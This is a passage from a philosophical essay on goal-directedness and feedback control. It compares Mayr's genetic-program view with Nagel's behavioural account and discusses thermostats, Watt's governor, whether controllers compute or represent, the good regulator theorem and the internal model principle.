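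According to Okasha, Nagel's main objection was that nobody sees the program. People judged that dogs dig for bones and that swallows fly to warmer places long before anyone had heard of DNA, so these judgements must rest on something else. Nagel concluded that a definition of goal-directedness should be based on behaviour. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), the philosopher Patrick Suppes agreed that we attribute goals without being able to examine an internal program.

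### Looking inside

Okasha offers Mayr a good defence by distinguishing how we tell that something belongs to a kind from what makes it belong to that kind. People could recognise water for thousands of years without knowing that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. In the same way, we may recognise goal-directed behaviour by watching it even if an unseen program makes it goal-directed. Mayr could therefore accept everything Nagel said about our judgements and keep his own theory. He had himself written that biologists infer the existence of a program from what an animal does.

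There are also good reasons to look beyond behaviour. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal for a moment and then drop it. Someone who tries one locked door and goes home has shown little persistence, but was still trying to get in. The same behaviour may also fit several goals equally well, as with the torpedo that might be aiming at a ship or at a loud noise.

Chemists eventually found the same two elements in every sample of water. Mayr's theory would need a similar result, but biologists have not found a program in every goal-directed process. Okasha thinks the idea of a genetic program is at best a metaphor, because the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. What genes do often depends on conditions around them, which is hard to reconcile with a program that starts the process by itself. He adds that a tadpole's growth into a frog and a salmon's journey home have quite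 different explanations, so understanding one does not help us understand the other.

We can open a machine to see whether it contains a program, instead of having to infer it. Only one of the two thermostats does, yet both compensate for an open window. If a defender of Mayr insisted that only the thermostat with the program is goal-directed, then being goal-directed would have nothing to do with how a machine deals with obstacles, and it would be hard to say why the distinction mattered.

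Mayr's reasons apply to more than programs. He wanted the goal to be something material that exists before the process begins, and the position of the knob on the bimetallic thermostat meets both conditions. The knob still points to 20 °C when the heater is too weak to warm the room, just as the salmon still has its goal when the stream is dry. His argument supports the idea that a goal-directed system contains some state that fixes which outcome it will pursue, and either a program or a knob can supply that state.

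Okasha reaches a similar view by a different argument. He suggests replacing Mayr's program with an inner representation of the goal, which need not be conscious. A system can use this representation by comparing its actual state with the goal and then changing its actual state. A thermostat also works this way, if the position of a knob can represent a temperature. Okasha leaves open whether growing embryos have such a representation.

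Suppes remarked in 1980 that the program view is consistent with Nagel's, which defines purpose by persistence and flexibility in reaching an outcome. That is true for many machines, and a microchip thermostat satisfies both views. But the two conflict as definitions, because they classify the timer and the bimetallic strip differently, and the program view seems wrong about both.

### Why people confuse programs with purposes

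Most people who confuse the two notions have never read Mayr. The simplest cause of the confusion is that most controllers built today contain computers, so someone who has met feedback only in devices with chips will naturally attribute their behaviour to the chip. But the float valve in a lavatory cistern controls the water level without a chip. The rising water lifts a float, which closes the valve, so the cistern refills to the same level after each flush. The kind of chip that runs a thermostat can also play a tune when a birthday card opens. It plays the same notes even if the loudspeaker has come loose, because it gets no feedback about the sound.

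The two meanings of "control" add to the confusion. A washing machine has both kinds of control. Its program takes it from washing to rinsing to spinning, and during the wash a thermostat holds the water at 40 °C. If the heating element burns out, a simple machine may still go through every stage in the right order with cold water. If the program sticks at the washing stage, the water stays at 40 °C but the clothes are never rinsed.

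Mayr's definition shifts from one meaning to another, from controlling a process to leading it to a goal. Information can control a process merely by fixing the order of its steps, but it usually has to do more to lead the process to a goal despite disturbances.

Names can also mislead, because programmers choose what to call the quantities in their programs. Suppose the programs for two heaters each store the number 20. In one program the number is called "goal", but the chip only shows it on a display, and a fixed timetable runs the heater. In the other it is called "x7", and the chip compares it with the sensor's reading every second. Changing "goal" to 22 changes only the display, while changing "x7" to 22 warms the room by about two degrees, so x7 is the reference value. Some reference values have no name and appear in no program. In the cistern, for example, the water level depends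 on the length and angle of the float's arm.

A simulation can mislead us more easily, because a good one has the right structure as well as the right names. Engineers often test a controller on a computer before they build it. One part of the program stands for the thermostat and another for the room. A number called "temperature" climbs to 20 and stays there, but the simulated thermostat does not warm the real room around the computer, which is at 15 °C. If an engineer then replaces the simulated room with a real sensor and heater, the same control instructions begin to keep a real room warm, because their connections have changed.

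In a sense, the simulation does control something. If a user overwrites the 20 with a 12, the program brings the number back up, so there is a closed loop around a number in the computer's memory. But a simulation can also predict what a controller would do without having a feedback loop of its own. For example, a program could use algebra to calculate the temperature at which a controller's room will settle, such as 19.7 °C on a cold night, and store the answer. If a user overwrites the 19.7 with a 12, it remains 12.

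The same caution applies to the model that closely matched a person's tracking in the 1993 experiment. The person moved a handle, but the model only calculated where a handle would go. The model's accuracy is evidence about the person.

People can also easily credit a machine with the purpose of whoever programmed it. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask held that any system with a purpose *for* it also has a purpose *in* it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* illustrates this with a cigarette lighter. Someone tired of buying matches designs it to light cigarettes, so lighting cigarettes is the purpose in the lighter. By the same reasoning, a compass has in it the purpose of showing where north is, however it does so. This way of talking is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it about the machine's own behaviour. For example, a lighter does nothing to relight its flame when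 the wind blows it out.

The difference between the programmer's purpose and the machine's is clearer when the machine produces random numbers. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called roulette purposeless. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* objects that people design a roulette table to produce random numbers and would consider it a costly failure if it did not. Both claims can be true. A programmer who writes software to draw lottery numbers has a clear purpose, and the software would defeat that purpose if it favoured any number.

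### "It only follows its program"

Others make the opposite mistake of arguing that a machine has no purposes because it only follows its program. The microchip thermostat does follow its program, but the program alone doesn't determine how long the heater runs. Under the same instructions, the heater may run for ten minutes in an hour on a mild evening and for fifty with a window open. The instructions make the heater respond to the temperature, which the heater in turn affects. With a working sensor and a strong enough heater, the machine keeps the room near 20 °C *by* following its program. The fact that it follows a program therefore doesn't rule out that its behaviour is directed at that temperature.

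The conclusion holds for the timer, which has instructions and no purpose. But the timer lacks a purpose because it does not respond to what happens in the room. The programmed thermostat does respond, so we cannot infer that it lacks a purpose just because it has instructions too.

The bimetallic thermostat has no program, but a sceptic could say just as truly that it only bends as heated metal must. If it can have a purpose although it only obeys the laws of physics, then a chip that replaces it can have one although it only obeys instructions. If the thermostat has no purpose, the reason cannot be that it follows a program. In a related point about organisms, Mayr said that everything that happens while a program operates obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and he saw no conflict between this and the existence of goals.

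A whole can have a goal that its parts lack. Some people who use the argument may be thinking of the processor, which carries out one instruction at a time, and none of these steps is directed at a warm room. Similarly, a single twitch of a salmon's muscle is not directed at a distant stream. To see that the salmon is heading for the stream, we have to look at how thousands of twitches together adjust to the currents it meets.

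A more serious version of the argument holds that the purpose belongs only to the engineer who wrote the program and the owner who chose the 20 °C. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes a requirement from the philosopher Gertrudis Van de Vijver that a genuinely purposive system must construct the representation of its purpose for itself. A thermostat clearly fails this test. But a gosling partly fails it too, because it did not choose to follow a parent, and its experience determines only whom it follows. Few people would conclude that the gosling is not really trying to keep up. Perhaps the requirement describes something else important, such as the ability to give up one goal and form another.

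Nahas avoids the difficulty about the gosling by arguing that a goal must belong to an agent, and that neither the cyberneticists' feedback nor Mayr's program makes something an agent. On this view, an organism is an agent because it pursues a way of life, so a gosling can have purposes even though it inherited its tendencies. That may be a better reason for denying that a thermostat has purposes, but it would apply equally to the bimetallic thermostat and the one with a program.

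## Does a feedback controller compute?

A thermostat with a microchip clearly computes. It is less clear whether controllers without chips do, and the example philosophers argue about most is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. If every feedback controller computes, feedback control is harder to distinguish from computation than it seems from comparing thermostats with and without microchips.

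### Two governors

A steam engine turns a flywheel, which drives the machines in a factory. The wheel slows when someone connects another loom and speeds up when the boiler gets hotter. Keeping the speed steady requires adjusting the valve that admits the steam. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two devices that could do this.

An imaginary computational governor measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to turn the valve, and turns it. Then it starts again. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, discusses an earlier version of the argument and lists the parts such a machine would need, including a speedometer, a pressure gauge, devices for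 the calculations, and an executive that keeps the operations in order.

In Watt's governor, the flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage closes the valve as the arms rise and opens it as they fall. Millers already used such a device to adjust the gap between their millstones in high winds.

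If θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, the arms move according to the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the gear ratio, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The second term is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arms down; g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms. The last term is friction, which opposes any movement of the arms, and r is its strength. At a steady speed the arms rest where the first two terms cancel, which happens when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²).

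The engine's speed depends in turn on the arms. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use a simple equation for this:

I dω/dt = k cos θ − G

Here I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, G is the load, and k cos θ is the turning force from the steam, which falls as the arms rise. Suppose the arms are half a metre long, the spindle turns as fast as the flywheel, and the load is half of k. The engine then settles at about 60 turns a minute, with the arms at 60° to the spindle. If the load rises by a tenth, the arms drop by about 3° and the engine settles at about 57 turns a minute. With the valve jammed, the same extra load would slow the engine until it stopped.

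The arms and the engine settle only if there is enough friction. For small departures from the steady speed, r must be greater than 2G/(Iω). With less friction the engine speeds up and slows down in growing swings, like the machine that overshot a moving light.

Each equation contains the other's variable. The engine's speed affects how the arms move, and the arms' angle affects how the speed changes. Two systems related in this way are *coupled*.

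### Van Gelder's argument

Van Gelder, like Cisek, argued against the view that thinking must be computation. He took computation to mean manipulating representations in a series of rule-governed steps. He argued that Watt's governor works without such steps, though a programmer might assume its job requires them.

The computational governor performs its operations in sequence, such as comparing two speeds and then measuring the pressure. Watt's governor has no such stages, because the arms, the valve and the engine all change together. We could divide this movement into stages, but we would have to choose where each one begins, since nothing in the device puts operations in order. The timing of the arms' movement depends only on the changing speed of the engine.

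Van Gelder argued that the governor has no representations. This is harder to show, because the arm angle seems to represent the engine's speed, but he gave four reasons for thinking it does not. First, engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations, and he saw nothing to gain by adding them. Second, correlation alone is not enough for representation. Third, the angle and the speed correlate properly only when the speed is steady. When the load changes, which is when the governor matters most, the arms lag behind. His fourth and deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too complex to describe as one thing standing for another.

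### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

The philosopher William Bechtel answered these points one by one in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He holds that a representation involves what it represents, the representation itself, and a user that acts on it. In the governor, the arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt needed the arms to turn the speed into a position that can.

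Bechtel therefore thinks that engineers explain the governor by what the arm angle stands for, even if they never use the word "representation". He agrees that correlation is not enough and that something must also use the arm angle as a representation, but he thinks the valve mechanism does so. In his view, the lag shows only that the arms sometimes misrepresent the speed, and a representation can be wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation detector's alarms represent radiation even though all of them so far have been false. In response to van Gelder's deepest reason, Bechtel argues that a thing can represent something and also help to change it.

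These are good replies, but Bechtel's account may count too many things as representations. A bicycle chain also turns the movement of the pedals into a form that the back wheel can use, yet few people would say that the chain represents the pedalling. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people hesitate for a similar reason to say that the governor's arms represent the speed, because the arms push the valve as well as carrying information to it. Hutson answers that the arms do represent the speed if we can separate the information they carry from the physical means of carrying it.

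An engineer could replace the governor's arms with an electrical speed sensor wired to a small motor on the valve, and still keep the engine steady. But a wire carrying a signal of the rider's pedalling speed to the back wheel would not move a bicycle, because the wheel needs the rider's energy. So it seems reasonable to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, at least in a modest sense.

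Even if Watt's governor has representation, as Bechtel argues, that does not show that it computes. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents a temperature, but few people would say that the thermometer calculates it. Van Gelder claimed that representation, computation, sequential operation and division into specialised parts usually occur together. If Bechtel is right, the governor has representation and specialised parts, but it still does not operate in sequence.

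### Eliasmith's criticisms

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor has no representations but objects to van Gelder's use of the word "computation". Newell and Simon regarded symbol systems as only one kind of computing system. Neural network researchers also say that their networks compute, although the networks need not manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Van Gelder had classed neural networks as non-computational, like the governor.

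Eliasmith also denies that the governor can do for van Gelder's theory what the Turing machine does for the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical object to which other kinds of computer have been proved equivalent, while the governor is one physical device. Saying that minds resemble it is not very informative unless we know which resemblances count. Van Gelder allows that representations in minds could take many forms, including the paths a system follows as its state changes. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not then have representations too.

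The complaint about the Turing machine is fair, but it concerns minds and does not affect van Gelder's claim about the governor. The point about the word "computation" does affect that claim. Van Gelder has a good case that the governor does not follow a procedure, but to conclude that it does not compute, he also needs the premise that all computing follows a procedure.

### The governor as an analog computer

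One could deny that premise by describing the governor as an analog computer. At a steady speed, the arms come to rest at the angle whose cosine is g/(l(nω)²), so one could say that they compute the angle from the speed. According to Wheeler, van Gelder anticipated this objection and replied that he had never denied that the governor computes in that sense. Wheeler adds that for computation to explain anything about thinking, it must involve more than carrying out a mathematical function. This seems right, because a chair spring also carries out a function when it produces a force proportional to its compression, but we would not usually say that it multiplies.

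Analog computers do more than the spring. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) recommends one of them, the MONIAC, as a better comparison for the mind than the governor. The economist Bill Phillips built the MONIAC in 1949 to model a national economy with coloured water. The flow through its pipes stood for income and spending, and economists could read results from it. If a pipe had the wrong width, the MONIAC would give a wrong answer about the economy. By contrast, the arms of Watt's governor don't need to reach exactly the angle in the formula, because a governor with a slightly different linkage would follow a different formula and might control the engine just as well.

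### Prediction in the governor

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg describe the governor in terms of *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, an animal predicts what it will sense and reduces its prediction errors by changing the prediction or acting to make it come true.

Baltieri and colleagues imagine an agent that senses the arm angle θ and expects it to be θ₀, the angle at which the engine can carry its present load. The agent changes its action *a* at the rate

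da/dt = −sπ(θ − θ₀)

Here θ − θ₀ is the prediction error, π is how far the agent trusts its reading, and s is how strongly its action affects the angle. Near its steady speed, the real engine follows a similar equation:

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀)

Baltieri and colleagues made the two match by setting π to k/I and s to sin θ₀. They also assumed that the agent's expectation returns to θ₀ so fast that it hardly changes. With these choices, the governor behaves as if it predicted an arm angle and worked the valve to make the prediction true.

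The researchers warn against taking this description literally. The agent's uncertainty about its readings is part of the description, and nobody could find it by taking a governor apart. They compare this with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons even though an electron does not calculate its distance from the other and then apply the right force. They also note that one could treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its surroundings.

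The observer therefore supplies the expectation and the uncertainty, but part of the description depends on how the governor works. Its arms move the valve in the direction that opposes a change in speed, and the equations would not match if the arms moved it the other way. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) draws a related distinction between being a model and having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings. The paper reserves having a model for systems such as brains, and suggests that having one may allow them to imagine things that have not happened.

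### How the definition decides the answer

On van Gelder's narrow definition, a device computes if it manipulates representations step by step according to rules. The computational governor meets this definition, but Watt's governor does not, even if its arm angle is a representation.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation more broadly, in mechanistic terms. A mechanism computes if its function is to transform states by a rule that does not depend on what the states are made of. Analog and digital computers can both qualify, and neither has to represent anything. For example, an adding machine can use gears or voltages, because only the differences between its states matter.

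This condition is stricter than it may seem. Corkscrews come in many designs and materials, but a corkscrew does not compute, because its job is to remove corks. A governor's job is to regulate the steam that reaches an engine, and a device that produced the right number but did not move the valve would not do that job. So on the mechanistic definition, Watt's governor as a whole does not seem to compute. Its arms are a borderline case, since an electrical signal could take their place. On this reading, a microchip thermostat as a whole does not compute either, because its job is to keep a room warm, although the chip inside it does compute.

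*When does a control system compute?* concludes that the governor does compute. Under the paper's definition, a device computes when its physical changes produce the result of an abstract calculation for some user. The device's states must represent the quantities in the calculation, and its changes must match the calculation closely enough. In the governor, the height of a sliding collar represents the engine's speed, the dimensions of the linkage fix a reference height, and the difference between the two heights moves the valve. The paper counts this as subtraction. The user is the steam engine, which receives the correction.

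Calling a steam engine a user is odd, since it has no question it wants answered. The paper accepts that the engine is only a proxy for the engineer who designed it. But then the governor computes because of its relation to an engineer. The same parts, assembled by accident, would control the engine just as well, although no engineer would have set them a problem.

According to the same paper, a toaster with a timer does not compute while it makes toast, because nothing compares the toast with a desired colour. This links computation too closely to feedback, since a digital timer counts seconds, and counting is computation on almost any definition.

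| What computing requires | Watt's governor | A chair spring |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a mathematical function | Computes | Computes |
| Manipulating representations in steps, by rules (van Gelder) | Does not compute | Does not compute |
| Having the function of transforming states by a rule, whatever they are made of (Piccinini) | Does not compute as a whole; the arms are borderline | Does not compute |
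| Yielding the result of a calculation for a user (*When does a control system compute?*) | Computes | Does not compute, unless someone uses it to calculate |

### The good regulator theorem

Some people think mathematicians have proved that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. They usually cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were true, even Watt's governor would have to be a model of the engine it regulates.

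The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes it as covering only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Each of these must be a *homomorphic image* of the system it regulates, roughly a simplified copy that preserves some of the system's structure.

Suppose a regulator detects each morning whether the weather is mild, cold or freezing. It has two identical heaters, and the room reaches 20 °C if it uses none on a mild day, one on a cold day and both on a freezing day. On cold days it could pick a heater at random, and the room would be just as warm. A simpler regulator always uses the left one. Its response then depends only on the weather, so we can write a table that pairs each kind of weather with a response. In the theorem, being a model means little more than having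 such a table. The theorem does not cover the regulator that picks at random.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also object in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby proved their claim only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. That assumption fits a heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer better than a thermostat, which never senses the weather. In the theorem, a regulator is better the less the outcome varies, even if nobody wants that outcome, so keeping a room always at 5 °C is as good as keeping it always at 20 °C.

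Conant and Ashby's theorem does not support their conclusion that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. A designer can build a thermostat without giving it any description of the house, and people controlled engines with Watt's governor long before James Clerk Maxwell analysed governors mathematically.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a different result, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it as the rigorous statement that plays a similar role in modern control theory. The principle is that, under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

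In its classic form, the principle applies to linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. The error must also shrink to zero, not just become small, even if the properties of the controlled system change slightly.

Once the error is zero, the controller must keep producing the output that cancels the disturbance, and it must do so without any error to drive it. If the disturbance is constant cold, the controller only needs to hold a value, which it can do if it works by raising its output until the error is gone.

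If the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a regular wave every 24 hours, the controller needs an internal oscillator with the same period to remove the error completely. The oscillator keeps the controller's output rising and falling even when the error is zero, which a stored value cannot do.

The "internal model" here is a model of the disturbance's pattern over time. It need not include the sun, the walls or anything else that explains the pattern. The principle also does not apply to controllers that leave a small error, such as the simple thermostat that holds a room at 19.7 °C, or Watt's governor, which let the engine slow from 60 to 57 turns a minute under a heavier load. The principle therefore does not prove that nothing can control its surroundings without a model of them.

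*The Algorithmic Regulator* describes results for nonlinear systems which show that, under further assumptions, engineers can build a working regulator that contains an internal model. The results do not show that every working regulator must contain one.

### Attributing beliefs to a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove a new theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some starting state from which it and its surroundings stay within a set of acceptable states forever. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs that change consistently with what it senses.

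In a simple example, a thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it senses 21 °C and on when it senses 19 °C, so the temperature stays between 19 and 21. An observer could say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 when the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 when the switch is off.

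These beliefs change as they should. While the switch is on, the thermostat "expects" the room to be at 20 or 21 degrees a minute later. If it then senses 21, it turns the heater off, and its new belief, that the room is at 20 or 21, is true. This belief is vaguer than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information it does not need.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and say we need not take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. They also reject the advice to build a model first, since a regulator may have only a trivial model.

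As in Baltieri and colleagues' account of the governor, the observer has to decide what counts as the agent, which states are acceptable and which beliefs to attribute. The agent's behaviour limits these choices, because the beliefs have to change consistently. But the theorem shows only that someone can describe a regulator as having a model, not that the regulator stores or uses one.

The definition of regulation is also broader than feedback control. In a cellar with perfectly regular conditions, a timer could keep the temperature acceptable forever without sensing it, and would count as a good regulator. The theorem covers only systems that change in separate steps and without randomness. The same four researchers had earlier proved a related result in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), but only for controllers that could observe the controlled system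 completely.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* represents both the world and the regulator as Turing machines. This may be useful for studying how much they have in common, but it assumes that the regulator computes, so a theorem about such regulators could not show that the spinning weights in Watt's governor compute.

### Turning a governor into a speedometer

Suppose an engineer disconnects the arms of Watt's governor from the valve and connects them to a pointer on a dial. The arms follow the same equation as before, and their angle still depends on the engine's speed. Someone can read the speed from the dial, so the angle still represents it. If the arms computed the angle before, they still do. But the device is now a speedometer, and it no longer opens the valve when an added loom slows the engine.

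If the engineer reconnects the arms backwards, so that they open the valve as they rise, the engine runs away, like the temperature in the room whose heater had crossed wires. The arms respond to speed in the same way in all three arrangements, but only one arrangement controls the engine. A controller may compute, as those with chips do, but it is a controller because its action reduces the error.

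## Which feedback systems have goals

A governor controls an engine's speed whether or not it computes anything. Its feedback may be enough to make holding that speed its goal, but then something must distinguish it from a marble in a bowl, which also returns to the same place after every push, though hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there. If feedback isn't enough, we need to know what else a goal requires.

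### Plasticity and persistence

Ernest Nagel denied that a program makes a process goal-directed, and defined goal-directedness by behaviour instead. A system shows *plasticity* if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It shows *persistence* if it keeps reaching the outcome, or heading for it, despite disturbances. A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both, since it can start from any tree and moves on if a branch has none.

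Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, sets out Nagel's more exact version, the *system-property account*. It concerns a system S with parts that affect whether S is in a state G. Nagel calls a change in one of these parts a *primary variation* if it would take S out of G were the other parts to stay as they were. S is directed at G if, over some range of primary variations, its other parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. The wider the range, the more strongly S is directed at G. Nagel's example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the muscles began to release more and nothing else changed, the blood would become too watery. In a healthy animal, the kidneys then remove more water, and the concentration returns to 90%. The account treats changes in the surroundings, such as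 a long drink, in the same way.

This definition does not mention wanting, believing or the future. If it works, we can use the ordinary language of cause and effect to say that a kidney and a governor are goal-directed in the same sense.

### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl also meets the definition, because it rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it. So does a pendulum in a gusty wind, which keeps returning to its lowest point. Nagel wanted to exclude both, because otherwise almost everything that settles into an equilibrium would be goal-directed and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

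He therefore added that the variables which compensate for each other must be *independent*, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other at any moment, within limits. An engine disconnected from its governor can run at any speed with the governor's arms at any angle. The speed and the angle match only because of the way someone has connected the two devices. The marble does not meet this condition because its position in the bowl, together with gravity, fixes the force that pulls it back.

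It is not clear exactly which variables Nagel meant. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau tries six versions of the condition and rejects them all.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets this, because its length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets this, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back |
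| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail this, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems fail this, because the two balance whenever the system works |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets this, because its forces stop balancing if someone smashes the bowl |
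| The connection between them is not simple and direct | Anyone can complicate a pendulum indefinitely without giving it a goal |

Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the marble is goal-directed to a low degree, since it returns only from places inside the bowl, while a homing missile can cope with a much wider range of disturbances. But that range seems the wrong measure, because widening the bowl to a kilometre would let the marble recover from enormous pushes without making it any more like something with a goal.

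A better test may be whether a system responds to a signal that can be wrong. The governor's arms carry a signal about the engine's speed, but if someone lifts them by hand, the valve closes even when the engine is running slowly. A lamp placed near a thermostat can similarly make its reading too high. A marble has no such signal, because the force that moves it depends directly on its position. Bedau's pendulums have none either. His most elaborate one hangs from a balloon on a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic crossing the Golden Gate Bridge, not on the bob's position. Some of Nagel's successors reached a similar result by requiring negative feedback, with something like a sensor.

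### A thermostat, a missile and lost keys

With that addition, Nagel's account sensibly implies that the thermostat is directed at a certain temperature at its sensor. This modest claim stays correct even when a nearby lamp warms the sensor while the room is cold.

A heat-seeking missile also qualifies, because it can start from many positions and turns when the plane turns. Suppose the plane drops a burning flare and the missile hits that instead. A missile that steers towards the hottest thing in view responds to a flare as it does to an engine. If we judge its goal by how it deals with disturbances, the goal was to reach the heat source, so the missile succeeded and the people who launched it failed. This is the same answer as for the thermostat beside the lamp. Rosenblueth and Wiener also accepted it, and pointed out that a weapon could persistently pursue targets its designer never intended.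 Tugby disagrees, and thinks that a missile fooled by a decoy has failed, because its goal was still to destroy its target.

A missile that runs out of fuel halfway never reaches its target, so the account has to include what would have happened under other conditions. The same applies to a person looking for keys that fell down a drain an hour ago. She can't get to the keys, but if they had been in the drawer, she would have picked them up and stopped looking.

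Such conditional statements are hard to get right. Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. It seems to be trying to get out, because it would leave if the door opened. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opens and stay where it is. The conditional would then be false, although the dog was trying to get out. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" doesn't help, because it uses the word we are trying to define. Adding "under ideal conditions" doesn't help either, since we would have to know the dog's goal to know which conditions were ideal.

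This is a bigger problem for the definition than for an investigator, who can open the door on several days and look for a pattern. If the dog would leave on most days, something about the dog makes that true, and a definition based only on behaviour leaves it out. In a thermostat, the corresponding thing is the knob. Nagel's account describes good evidence that the person with the lost keys has a goal, but it doesn't seem to describe what having the goal is.

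### Benefit

Suppose a camera tracks a pendulum and a motor pushes the bob back to the middle whenever it strays. The machine has a sensor and a feedback loop, but it does nobody any good. Bedau would say it still has no goal. In his view, marbles and pendulums have no goals because they lack value, not because they are too simple.

Bedau imagines an animal with an organ like a marble in a bowl, which keeps the animal balanced as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble rolls just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its rolling now benefits the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Belonging to a larger system would not be enough, since a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without anything in it having a goal. Someone taking an interest in where the marble goes would not be enough either, because Bedau thinks a thing can benefit only if it has interests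 of its own, apart from what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither, but not for a whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to keep going.

The example shows that benefit can give the marble a *function*, which is not the same as a goal. As Okasha says, we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. In Bedau's animal, the marble works as a sensor. The animal's balancing is goal-directed because its muscles respond to the marble and move the body, which moves the marble. The solar system has no such loop, so it is not a fair comparison.

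A behaviour's goal can also differ from its benefit. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day and so keep the light around them fairly constant, as experimenters can confirm with artificial lights. This behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that varies with the light, such as safety from predators.

Machines raise a further problem for Bedau. If the owner of a house dies without heirs and the heating stays on, it still holds the rooms at 20 °C the next day, but nobody benefits. If benefit is necessary for goal-directedness, the heating stopped being goal-directed overnight although nothing in it changed. Bedau could accept this, but "goal-directed" would then describe the owner more than the heating.

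### Self-maintenance

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama start from the idea that a system can fail to reach its goal. An *attractor* is a state towards which a system tends, as the marble tends towards the bottom of the bowl. If goals were simply attractors, wherever a system ended up would count as its goal, so no system could fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

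Barandiaran and Rama argue that the missing element is a norm, a standard by which some outcomes are failures. They find it in the way organisms maintain themselves. A living body constantly rebuilds itself, and each part relies on the others to do their work. The heart ought to pump at a certain rate because the lungs, the liver and other organs depend on it. Barandiaran and Rama think that behaviour is organised in a similar way. Habits support one another as organs do, and together they make up a way of acting that the animal maintains. A particular goal sets a standard for the animal's behaviour because of its place in this whole.

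In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a favourite kind of glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, so the guest goes to a shop and then to a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to give up on ginger ale and look for another way to feel comfortable and sociable, which was the purpose of the drink. Barandiaran and Rama argue that goals are nested like this, and that a goal has to shape behaviour from start to finish. Someone who happens to find a €50 note on the pavement, for example, was not walking in order to find it. Once the agent starts acting, it must be able to compensate for disturbances or change its method. Success must lead to something else, and failure must lead the agent to adjust, try another way or give up. Giving up must also affect what the agent does next. A broken washing machine that repeats one cycle forever doesn't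 meet these requirements.

Barandiaran and Rama test the idea on a well-known mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant searches at A again. They explain this as a conflict between the goal of getting the toy and a habit of reaching towards A. The search is still goal-directed. Infants adjust if the box moves while they are crawling to it, and after searching in the wrong place they look more at the people around them, which suggests that the infants expected to find the toy.

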